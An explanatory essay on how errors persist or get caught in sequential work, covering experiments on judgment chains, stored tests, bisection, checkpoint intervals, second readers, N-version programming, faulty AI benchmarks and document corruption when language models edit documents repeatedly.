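In the other two experiments, the researchers created expertise by training. Participants estimated how many dots a picture contained, and a random half first learned to imagine a grid of nine squares, count the dots in a typical square and multiply by nine. In the third experiment, with 457 participants, trained participants were off by 27 percent on average and untrained participants by 56 percent. The researchers then put people into chains of two, in every combination of trained and untrained.

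Pairs of trained people gave the most accurate final estimates, and pairs of untrained people the least accurate. Mixed pairs did better when the trained person came second. Trained people changed an untrained predecessor's estimate more often than a trained one's. Untrained people changed both kinds of estimate about equally often, and they tended to make a trained person's estimate worse. Under these conditions, an early mistake does little harm if someone capable comes later, but good early work may not last.

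### A model of when people change an answer

Mayer and Heck (2025), in *Modeling dependent group judgments*, turned the explanation into a mathematical model. Each person has a range of values that seem plausible to them, in the form of a bell curve centred on the true answer. Experts have a narrow range and novices a wide one. If an inherited answer is x away from the truth and the person's range has a standard deviation of w, the probability that they change it is

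G + (1 − G) × 4 × [Φ(x/w) − ½]²

G is the person's general tendency to change things, and Φ(x/w) is the share of the bell curve that lies below the inherited answer. When a person changes the inherited answer, their new answer is still drawn towards it, and more strongly the less they know.

Suppose that someone inherits a height of 390 metres for the Eiffel Tower, which is 330 metres tall. With G at 27 percent, a typical value in the model, an expert and a novice might behave as follows:

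| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of plausible heights | 20 m | 80 m |
| Chance of changing the answer | 99.6% | 49% |
| New answer, on average | 342 m | 378 m |

The novice leaves the wrong figure unchanged about half the time, and otherwise usually replaces it with one close to it. The expert removes four fifths of the error in one turn.

Mayer and Heck built the model to match their earlier results, so its agreement with those results is weak evidence for it. The model also made a new prediction: chains would beat averages in small groups but lose this advantage in large ones. An average keeps improving as more errors cancel out, whereas in a chain each new person can spoil a good answer. They tested this with 27 chains of 20 people placing cities on maps. After six people, the chains were more accurate than averages from groups of the same size, but after 20 there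 was no significant difference. Most of the improvement came in the first few turns.

Longer chains can also do well. Mayer and Heck cite work by Miller and Steyvers in which people put items in order, working in a few chains of up to 65 contributors. The chains' answers were more accurate than the combined judgments of people working independently.

The model depends on two conditions that a real chain may not meet. First, people must differ in how much they know, because otherwise leaving an answer alone doesn't shift influence towards better-informed people. Second, each person's range must be centred on the truth, so that even novices are as likely to guess too high as too low. When Mayer and Heck gave everyone an error in the same direction, smaller for experts than for novices, the simulated chains became less accurate than the average. They doubt that chains in experiments would move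 away from the truth, since real biases probably take a more complicated form. But programmers can easily share a bias, such as the habit of accepting a blank row of marks because it looks familiar.

Other research suggests that seeing earlier answers can help or harm. *Expertise-Weighing of Judgments in Wisdom of Crowds* (Mayer, 2022) describes a study by Becker and colleagues in which people improved their estimates after seeing an evenly weighted average of others' estimates. When the average gave one person extra weight, people moved towards it whether or not it was accurate, and a chain gives all the weight to the latest version.

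### What people know about their predecessors

*Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration*, a 2025 preprint, reports five experiments on whether contributors' willingness to correct an answer depends on who they think gave it. Participants learned the previous person's level of expertise in the first experiment (85 people), gender in the second (186) and group membership in the third (302). None of these significantly affected how often or how much they changed the answer. A fourth experiment, with 538 people, again found no effect of expertise. The fifth, with 878, did find one, but it was smaller than the smallest effect the researchers considered important.

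The preprint presents this as good news because it suggests that such chains resist simple prejudices. But it also means that participants made little use of information that should have helped them, since an expert's answer deserves more trust than a novice's. The number of times others had left an answer unchanged did influence participants, although it can be a poor guide to whether anyone had checked the answer.

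### When chains correct and when they copy

In the tasks where chains improved, a person could judge the whole artefact quickly. Participants in the first expertise experiment had at most 40 seconds for each city, but they only needed to look at a map. A relay player whose turn ended before they understood the program could neither confirm nor reject the inherited work, so their leaving it unchanged was not evidence of its quality.

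Speed can't be the whole explanation, because the blurred passages were short too. Errors on the maps could be corrected gradually, since moving a misplaced mark for Rome in the right direction improved it even if the mark was still off. In the blurred passage, a correct change could make the text look worse. Replacing "you" with the correct word, "in", would have produced "ask about anything in need me". A worker had to doubt several words at once to escape the mistaken reading.

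Programs can trap people in the same way. Suppose a relay player had noticed that the program missed 9876543210 and, without finding the cause, had added an instruction to count that number separately. A later player who repaired the faulty line would make the program count the number twice, changing the ten-digit total from a correct 1 to an incorrect 2. That player might well undo the repair. Players also couldn't tell from Project Euler's verdict that they were getting closer.

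Someone who joins the chain after the error must also have the skill to recognise it. Mayer and colleagues limited their experiments to tasks in which people who can't find the right answer can still recognise it when somebody else does. Recognising the right answer is harder on matters of judgment, which Wikipedia articles often involve, and a repair to an unfamiliar program may be no easier to assess. Skill can also depend on what a person sees first, since several people could read the blurred warning when they started from empty boxes.

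The relay's volunteers were programmers, and some could presumably have recognised the faulty line if they had understood the code around it. But with ten minutes, even a skilled volunteer may have been in much the same position as the untrained participants in the dot experiment, who changed good and bad estimates from their predecessors about equally often.

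## Tests and checkpoints along the chain

A relay player who spent a turn reading the code carefully could pass on very little of what they learned, so the next player would have had to read it all again. A *stored test* is a check that one contributor saves with the artefact so that later contributors can repeat it. In programming, it is usually a short piece of code that runs the main program and compares the result with the expected one.

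### Checks that stay with the work

The simplest stored test is a small case with a known answer. For the relay's puzzle, this could have been the ten-digit count, which should be 1. If one player had saved that test, every later player could have seen the silent error, including those who would never have thought of 9876543210.

An *assertion* is a condition that must hold at a given point in the work. In the relay's program, one such condition is that the mark for the digit just added is on. If the bug worked as reconstructed earlier, a program with that assertion would have stopped at its first number, close to the faulty line. The ten-digit test shows only that there is an error, not where it is.

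People can also write an assertion without knowing the right answer. William Shanks dropped a zero in a term whose digits repeat every 210 places, so comparing each digit with the one 210 places earlier would have exposed the error.

Programmers use *regression tests* to check whether something that used to work still does. They rerun all the stored tests after every change, and many teams add one whenever they repair a bug. This helps against bad repairs, such as the 60 that broke working code in the experiment by Böhme and colleagues.

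The main advantage of a stored test in a chain is that repeating it takes almost no time. Suppose a player uses a full ten-minute turn to write one, and each of the next 40 players needs six seconds to run it and read the result. Writing and running the test takes 14 minutes in total. If those 40 players each used a turn to read the code instead, that would take 400 minutes. Players also need no orientation time to use the test, since someone who understands nothing about digits and marks can still see that the program returned 0 when the correct result was 1.

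But running a test 41 times does not amount to 41 independent checks, because a test that misses an error once will keep missing it for as long as the test and the relevant code stay the same. A relay test with nine-digit numbers, which are too short to expose the bug, would have passed in every turn. A new reader might notice what others overlooked. Stored tests work best against errors that somebody has anticipated, and they catch those errors in the turn when they enter.

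### Finding the turn that broke the program

When a test fails late in a chain, the contributors know something is wrong but not who introduced the error. If they have kept the earlier versions, they can find out by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of versions they need to search.

Suppose the program gives a wrong answer after turn 41, and the error entered at turn 17. The search would then go like this:

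| Version tested | Result | Turns still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | wrong | 1 to 21 |
| 11 | right | 12 to 21 |
| 16 | right | 17 to 21 |
| 19 | wrong | 17 to 19 |
| 18 | wrong | 17 and 18 |
| 17 | wrong | 17 |

Six tests are enough because each test halves the possibilities, so six can distinguish up to 64. A chain of 1,000 turns would need only ten. The searcher then reads one turn's changes instead of the whole program.

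Git, a widely used system for storing versions of a program, has a command called "git bisect" for finding the version that introduced an error. The user marks one version as good and one as bad, and Git selects versions between them to test. The user can also skip versions or supply a test for Git to run automatically.

Bisection depends on a test that reliably separates good versions from bad ones. If each of six results has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, all six will be right only 53 percent of the time, and a single wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. The program must also have worked at some point. If the relay's faulty line was already there when the program first produced a count, no version passed the ten-digit test, and bisection would have had no good version to start from.

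People also forget to save versions and run tests, especially when absorbed in something else. In *How Cost Reduction in Recovery Improves Performance in Program Design Tasks*, Steinert and Hirschfeld (2015) tried out their own tool that does both in the background after every change. They gave 22 students two hours on each of two days to improve the code of a small computer game. On the second day, half of the students had the tool.

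The second game was harder. Students with ordinary tools averaged 371 points, down from 628 in the first game, while students with the new tool averaged 536, up from 488. The difference between these changes is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is limited because Steinert alone scored all the work and the students with the tool had also had a tutorial on its benefits. The points also measured how much the students improved the code, not how many errors they caught.

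The researchers excluded one result that is more relevant to early errors. A student with ordinary tools handed in a game that did not work. The record of changes showed that the student had broken it about half an hour into the session and kept working until the end. The game came with tests, but they did not cover everything. Steinert and Hirschfeld found that the fault was hard to repair afterwards.

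### How often to check

Some checks are too expensive to repeat every turn. Suppose a thorough check costs C turns of work, and the chain makes one every m turns. Checking then costs C/m per turn. Suppose also that each turn has a small probability p of introducing an error, and that all the work between an error and the next check is useless. On average an error enters halfway between two checks, so it wastes about m/2 turns. The total cost per turn is roughly

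C/m + pm/2

Longer intervals reduce the first part and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

m = √(2C/p)

If a check takes one turn and p is 2 percent, as in the earlier model of survival, the best interval between checks is ten turns.

| Turns between checks | Cost of checking, per turn | Work lost, per turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
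| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 41 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

A rough guess at p is good enough, since checking twice or half as often as the ideal raises the total only from 0.20 to 0.25. Checking only at the end raises it to more than twice the minimum.

John W. Young published this formula in 1974, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, to work out how often to save the state of a long computation in case the machine crashed. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, while an undetected error spoils the work done between the error and the next check. The average loss is half an interval in both cases, so the mathematics is the same.

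The best interval between checks depends heavily on how long each check takes. If a stored test takes a hundredth of a turn, or six seconds in the relay, the best interval is a single turn, and the total overhead falls from 0.20 to 0.02. This is the reason for rerunning quick tests after every change and running slow checks less often.

The formula assumes that each check finds every error and never raises a false alarm. If each check finds only half of the errors present, an error lasts one more interval on average. The best interval then shortens to about six turns, and the total cost rises to 0.35. This calculation still assumes that each check has a fresh chance of finding the error, which a stored test doesn't have.

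It also assumes that an error ruins everything after it, but often only part of the later work depends on the mistake. If each check takes one turn and an error wastes only a tenth of the work that follows, the best interval between checks grows from ten turns to about 32. How often to check therefore depends on how much damage an error does before it is caught, and software engineers disagree about how much that is.

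### Whether late repairs cost more

Many programmers believe that an error costs far more to repair the longer it stays in a project. The best-known source is Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which combined figures from IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. In Boehm's chart, the cost of a repair in a large project rises about a hundredfold before the customer receives the program. The rise is smaller in small projects.

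*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found little evidence for the belief that errors are harder to fix the later they are found. The reasoning behind the belief is plausible, since one wrong sentence in the description of what a program should do can lead to hundreds of lines of code, along with tests and manuals, that someone later has to change. But many people had repeated the claim and few had checked it. Nearly every citation the paper followed led back to Boehm's book or related works, and it found only nine sources with evidence from real projects. A 2004 NASA report listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's had data from real projects, and four of the others were invented examples.

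Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time and about 47,000 defects. They estimated the time per defect by dividing the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed. These are some of the medians, in minutes:

| Where the mistake arose | Found in the first review | Found when testing one part | Found when testing parts together | Found when testing the whole system |
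|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Only one difference was statistically significant, and none was close to a hundredfold increase. The significant one was a threefold rise, from 8 to 24 minutes, for planning mistakes that developers found only when testing individual parts.

This is good evidence against a universal law, but it doesn't show that delay has no effect. Menzies and colleagues were looking for a very large effect, in which a late repair takes longer than the repairs at all earlier stages added together, so a smaller increase could still be real. The tests that combined several parts had higher median repair times in all three rows of the table, and the slowest tenth of repairs to requirements took at least 126 minutes in system tests, compared with 42 in the first review.

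The projects were also unusual in that they all used the Team Software Process, a method designed to remove errors early. Two of the four researchers worked for the organisation that developed it. Half the projects lasted no more than 61 days. The data stop before delivery, so they leave out errors that customers found. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM had reported that, in large projects, such errors cost more than a hundred times as much to fix as those found earlier. Menzies and colleagues could not confirm those ratios because nobody had published the underlying data.

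A relay of 41 ten-minute turns is closer to these short projects than to the large systems in Boehm's chart. Correcting the faulty line would probably have taken seconds at any point in the chain. With a late discovery, players would have lost time searching for the bug or improving a program that could not produce the right answer.

### When the test is wrong

Later contributors build on stored tests, so a mistake in a test can survive too. A test that is too lax lets faulty work through, while one that is too strict rejects correct work. In the second case, a contributor who trusts the test may damage a sound program to make it pass.

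*Benchmarks* are sets of problems with stored tests or answers that developers use to compare AI systems, and they show how common such mistakes can be. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. An AI system receives the report and the code and has to write a repair. The repair must pass the tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own repair, as well as regression tests. The system can't see any of these tests.

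In 2024 the AI company OpenAI tried to remove the unfair problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Eighteen months later it announced that many of those were faulty too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems and found serious faults in 59.4 percent.

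That figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and faulty tests are one reason a model fails. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the 500, and the 362 it did not cover may contain more. If nobody could fairly solve those 82, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent, so there was little room left to measure progress.

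Most of the faulty tests were too strict. In one problem, the programmers had named a new function "get_annotation", and their tests required that name. The bug report didn't include it, so a correct repair with a different function name would fail. Another problem described one bug, but its tests covered three.

Some models passed such tests anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the problem didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced it. The model had apparently seen this information in training. The test results therefore couldn't prove that a model was skilled or that a repair was bad.

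OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The next day, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* objected to this advice. An outside auditor reports on the same page that between 15 and 24 percent of the problems are unsolvable, and that the benchmark's maintainers did not reply when told. OpenAI later ran its own audit and withdrew its recommendation.

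In that audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents then examined the flagged problems under a researcher's supervision, and OpenAI counted 200 as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a problem, counted 249, or 34.1 percent. Neither group examined the 445 problems that the filter had passed, so both figures leave out any faults there.

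By then the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A model with that score fails 144 problems, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that OpenAI counted as broken. Lax tests explain some of those passes. They were the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's problems according to the engineers, and in 4.1 percent according to the AI-assisted review.

Errors have also turned up in mathematics, where a problem has one right answer. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that the research group Epoch AI compiled with expert mathematicians and funding from OpenAI. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated the original error rate at 7 percent and mentioned known, uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an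 AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

Human reviewers then went through the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the version released on June 12 addressed errors in 42 percent of them, correcting 135 of the 350 problems and removing 12. This share covers the whole collection, so it isn't inflated by selecting suspicious cases, although some of the errors may have been minor.

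| Benchmark | Problems examined closely | Faulty share of those | Faulty share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which a model often failed | 59% | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, which a filter flagged | 70% or 87% | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | all 350 | 42% | 42% |

FrontierMath dates from 2024, so its oldest errors lasted about as long as those in SWE-bench Verified. One reason may be that a faulty test is hard to notice while the people or systems taking it are still weak. Suppose 10 of 100 tests reject every answer, and a system solves 20 percent of the problems. It fails 82 tests, and only two of those failures are correct answers. A system that solves 90 percent fails 19, and nine of those are correct answers. Anyone who looks into the stronger system's failures will soon find the faulty tests. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath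 Tier 4* reports that two faulty problems were found during an evaluation of GPT-5.2 Pro, which had solved both without getting credit.

By the time of the correction, other conclusions already rested on the faulty problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled the results of many models and found that 57 percent of the problems in the three easier tiers had been solved by at least one model. It guessed that further attempts would raise this to 70 percent at most, allowed 10 percent for errors in the benchmark, and concluded that the remaining 20 percent were probably too hard for the models of the time. Epoch AI called the 10 percent allowance conservative, but the review eight months later found an error rate more than four times as high.

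## Second readers and independent repetition

A stored test catches only the kinds of error it covers. A second reader may notice others, so many organisations have two people check the same work. How much the second person adds depends largely on whether they miss the same errors as the first.

### The ideal case

An *independent check* is one whose chance of missing an error does not depend on what earlier contributors or checkers missed. As in the simple model of a chain, k independent reviewers who each find a given error with probability d will all miss it with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

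1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of an inspector who identifies 70 percent of suspect components. A second inspector, equally good and fully independent, would raise this to 91 percent, and a third to 97.3 percent.

Reviewers can fall short of these figures even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding each easy error and a 10 percent chance of finding each hard one. The average d is 50 percent, so the formula gives 75 percent of the errors found by two reviewers and 88 percent by three. Two would actually find 59 percent and three 64 percent. The errors left over are mostly the hard ones, as in a long chain.

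### Group inspection

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM published a formal method for inspecting programs, in which a team examines one part of a program line by line and a moderator manages the process. Panko (2007) writes in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* that Fagan's method requires a team because individuals typically catch fewer than half of the errors in real inspections. Panko estimates that one round of team inspection removes 60 to 80 percent of errors.

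Two experiments with planted errors can be compared with the ideal. In a 1997 study by Johnson and Tjahjono, which Panko summarises, people inspected program code. In Panko's 1999 experiment, the 60 students first inspected a spreadsheet alone, then met in groups of three to inspect it again. The last column applies the formula to the individual results.

| | One person | Group of three | Three independent people |
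|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 23% | 44% | 54% |
| Spreadsheet | 63% | 83% | 95% |

The groups found many more errors than individuals, but fewer than the formula predicts. The spreadsheet students had done their first inspection alone, so they could not have influenced one another's searches at that stage. The groups most likely fell short because some errors were hard for nearly everyone to find.

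The meetings themselves contributed very little. None of the 20 groups found an error that no member had already found alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found. Somebody could have combined the three lists without a meeting, and Panko questions whether the group phase is necessary.

Combining readers' lists of errors helped most with the errors that were hardest for individuals to find. If 30 percent of people find an error alone, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one of three independent readers will find it, but extra readers can add little when 95 percent of people find the error alone.

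### Programs that fail together

Engineers have tried to get independence through *N-version programming*, in which several programmers or teams separately write a program from the same description. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. Some systems use only two programs and stop when they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by enough. In the Gothenburg area, railway signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

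These designs depend on the programs rarely making the same mistake at the same time. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a well-tested reference program.

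Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. A blog post, The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), calculates that independent failures would have coincided on only about 127 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities also failed together.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the programs rounded numbers before comparing them, so borderline cases came out wrong. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

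Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may lead different people to the same mistake. Another possibility was that testing removes individual slips and leaves shared misunderstandings. They did not blame the task description, which they had already corrected after problems in an earlier experiment.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus's *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) used AI systems instead of students. The researchers combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts at the original task. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests.

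The table compares the two experiments. A group of three programs counts as failing a test when at least two of them fail it. Knight and Leveson did not report results for groups of three, so that figure is calculated from their published counts.

| In one million tests | 27 student programs | 48 AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Shared failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
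| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | 37 | 131 |

Voting reduced the average number of failures by a factor of 19 for the students' programs and by a factor of three for the AI-written ones. If failures had been fully independent, three student programs would have failed together only about once in a million tests. In each experiment, one very poor program accounted for about half of the individual failures, so part of the benefit came from outvoting it.

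The AI-written programs failed less often individually, but many of the faulty ones failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. The circle through the points can be much larger. If two points are ten units apart and the third is one unit above the point midway between them, a circle of radius 5 encloses all three, but the circle through them has a radius of 13. Because this is a mistake about geometry, writing the program in another language doesn't prevent it, and it appeared in programs from several tools.

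Both experiments used the same small problem, so the amount of overlap may differ in other work. But they show that people or systems working separately can still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded that leaving diversity to chance may not be enough, and noted that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change their designs to avoid them.

### Knowing that somebody else has checked

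A checker who knows someone else has examined the same work may also look less carefully. Psychologists call it *social loafing* when people make less effort in a group than they would alone.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for this effect in an experiment with 42 students who inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked first. The researchers had actually prepared the marks, which were all correct for the first three quarters of the experiment but left out five defects in the last quarter.

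Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for those working after the robot. The two groups spent about the same time on each picture, examined about the same area, and rated their own effort similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who worked after the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw.

The second check was still useful. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students who checked after it would have raised the total to about 98 percent, if they removed no correct marks. Students working alone found about 80 percent. But the reduced attention roughly doubled the number of defects left at the end, from 0.8 to 1.7 per person. These figures are based on only five defects that the robot missed, and the participants had just seen it perform perfectly for most of the session.

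### Hiding the first checker's results

One possible remedy is to hide the first person's results from the second. Cymek tested this in two experiments that imitated mammogram reading. Participants searched noisy images for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. Only one image in ten contained an E.

In the first experiment, the second inspectors did not see the first inspectors' marks. People in pairs worked as hard as people alone, and each pair found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for one person alone. Two independent people with the solo detection rate would have found about 64 percent. The pairs did better than that because each member found slightly more targets than a person working alone, although this difference could be due to chance.

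In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. The marks were correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. These inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for those who inspected first. Yet they found about as many of the nine unmarked targets as people working alone (3.1 compared with 3.2) and raised fewer false alarms.

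This experiment therefore doesn't confirm the loss of attention seen with the circuit boards, but each condition had only about 20 people, so a modest loss could have gone unnoticed. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, participants checked chemical products while doing other tasks. The second checkers checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's results, but not when those results were hidden. A heavy workload may encourage people to rely on a partner, but it can't explain the circuit-board result, because those participants had nothing else to do.

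Even in the experiment with chemicals, pairs found more faults than individuals. Adding a person has helped less when two people monitor an automated system at the same time. Cymek cites two aviation studies in which pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals. In a simulated chemical plant, pairs did not check significantly more decisions than people working alone, even when a decision counted as checked if either member had checked it, apparently because each member left much of the checking to the other.

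### Double checks in medicine

Hospitals often ask a second nurse or doctor to confirm a dose. This can catch a wrong dose in the chart only if the second person works out the dose again instead of comparing the syringe with the chart.

In interview studies that Cymek reviews, researchers warned that double-checking doses can reduce each person's sense of responsibility. They also reported that staff may skip the second check under time pressure or defer to a senior colleague. Interviews can show how a check can fail, but not how often it fails or how many wrong doses it prevents.

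Studies directly comparing one radiologist with two in reading mammograms have had mixed results. Some found that two detected slightly more cancers, while others found no difference. In one study, the increase in false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. False alarms matter because a screening programme has to call healthy women back for further tests. In another study, hiding the first reader's diagnosis from the second reader led to marginally more detected cancers and slightly more false alarms.

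Adding a second reader tends to increase false alarms if the hospital acts whenever either reader reports a problem. If each reader wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy patients, independently of the other, then 9.75 percent will be flagged by at least one reader. If the hospital acts only when both agree, the false alarm rate falls to 0.25 percent, but two independent readers who each detect 70 percent of cancers will agree on only 49 percent of them. The readers could instead discuss the cases on which they differ, which would take more time but might avoid some of the errors under either rule.

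### Doing the work twice

In *independent repetition*, two people or two chains do the same work without seeing each other's results, and someone then examines any differences. A disagreement shows that at least one result is wrong, even if both look plausible, so nobody has to spot the error by reading.

In the relay, a second player who wrote a correct program from scratch would have got a different total from the faulty program's. The players would then have known to look for an error, and they could have found where the programs diverged by trying shorter numbers. D. F. Ferguson exposed William Shanks's error in π in much the same way.

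*Double data entry* applies the method to records. Two people separately type the same paper forms into a computer, a program lists every difference, and somebody checks the paper to settle each one. Suppose each person mistypes one entry in 200, independently of the other. Each then makes about 50 mistakes in 10,000 entries, but both mistype the same entry only about once in 40,000. Comparing the two versions therefore exposes nearly every typing mistake. It does not expose figures that were already wrong on the form, and it can miss a handwritten 1 that looks like a 7, because both people may type 7.

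Repetition doubles the work and gives up some of the benefits of building on what others have done. In *An Iterative Dual Pathway Structure for Speech-to-Text Transcription*, Liem, Zhang and Chen (2011) tried to keep those benefits by running two chains side by side. They turned speech transcription into an online game for Harvard undergraduates and divided the recordings into ten-second clips.

The game assigned players to the two chains alternately. Each player heard a clip, saw the latest transcripts from their own chain, and could correct them. They never saw the other chain's transcripts, but they earned points for matching its two most recent ones, so copying the transcripts they saw did not guarantee a good score. A clip was finished when four transcripts in a row, two from each chain, were identical.

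Players corrected some inherited mistakes. In one clip, a speaker called the name Rhett three times. The first player heard "red", a later player changed it to "Fred", and the player after that wrote "Rhett". However, when players changed an incorrect transcript, they made it more accurate only 63 percent of the time.

The two-chain method got 96.6 percent of the words right, compared with 93.6 percent when players transcribed clips without seeing anyone else's work. The comparison is weak because the two groups heard different clips, and Liem and colleagues suspected that the players working separately got easier ones. They also didn't test one chain alone, so the experiment can't show how much the second chain contributed.

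Agreement between the chains was a useful but imperfect sign of accuracy. In finished clips, which had four identical transcripts, 97.4 percent of words were correct, compared with 95.5 percent in unfinished ones. Players tended to write what they thought the speaker should have said. They corrected the speaker's grammar, swapped "a" and "the", and added words such as "that". People in both chains had these habits, so both chains could contain the same wrong word.

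The chains also need separate starting points. In *Don't Count on ASR to Transcribe for You*, Levit, Huang and colleagues (2017) warn that showing people a computer's transcript biases their own. Liem and colleagues used a computer transcript to score the first players but did not show it to them. If players in both chains had started by correcting it, both chains could have kept the same early error, and their agreement could have looked like confirmation.

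### Estimating what both readers missed

Two independent readers can also estimate how many errors neither of them found. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one reader finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reader found six of the first reader's 12, which suggests that they find about half of all errors. If their own 10 errors are half of the total, there are 20. The general formula is

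total errors ≈ (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

or 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the readers found 16 different errors, so an estimated four remain.

The method can work well when the errors are about equally hard to find and the readers don't influence each other. In Cymek's first experiment, the first inspectors found an average of 4.5 targets in each quarter of the session and the second inspectors 4.1. The pairs found 6.4 different targets, so both inspectors must have found about 2.2 of them. These averages give an estimate of about 8.4 targets, close to the true number of nine.

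With counts this small, however, chance has a large effect. If the readers in the earlier example had shared five errors instead of six, the estimate would have been seven unfound errors. If they had shared seven, it would have been about two.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the work also contains ten errors that neither reader knows enough to recognise. The readers' lists don't change, so the formula still gives 20 errors in total and four unfound, although 14 are unfound.

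Errors that are merely hard to find cause the same problem. Suppose there are 40 errors, 20 easy and 20 hard, and each reader has a 90 percent chance of finding each easy one and a 10 percent chance of finding each hard one. Each reader will find about 20 errors, and about 16 of these will be on both lists. The formula gives a total of 25, and the readers have found 24 between them, so only one seems to be left. In fact, about 16 remain, nearly all of them hard.

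The estimate can also be too high. If one reader concentrates on the calculations and the other on the wording, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly all of them. If the second reader can see the first reader's marks and only confirms them, the overlap grows and the estimate falls, although the number of remaining errors has not changed.

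## Chains in which AI systems do the work

When people ask an AI system to edit a document repeatedly, the edits may be spread across many separate sessions. In each session, the language model may have only the current document and the latest instruction, much like a relay player with no notes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests what happens to documents in such chains.

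### Making an edit and undoing it

The DELEGATE-52 benchmark contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and cooking. The main document in each set is 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process.

Laban and colleagues followed every edit with its inverse so that they could score thousands of edits without writing out the correct result of each one. In one example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts. Ten such round trips make a chain of 20 steps.

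Each field has its own program that compares the returned document with the original. For recipes, ingredients and steps each count for 40 percent of the score, and tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not. Laban and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate how similar the documents were, but its ratings were a poor substitute for the programs' scores. For documents of similar length, they explained less than a quarter of the variation in those scores.

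They ran the chains with 19 models, which on average lost or damaged about half of the content in 20 steps. The table gives the scores of the three best models and three others. The values in its last column are calculated by assuming that every round trip preserves the same share of the remaining content as the first.

| Model | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 20 steps with constant decay |
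|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
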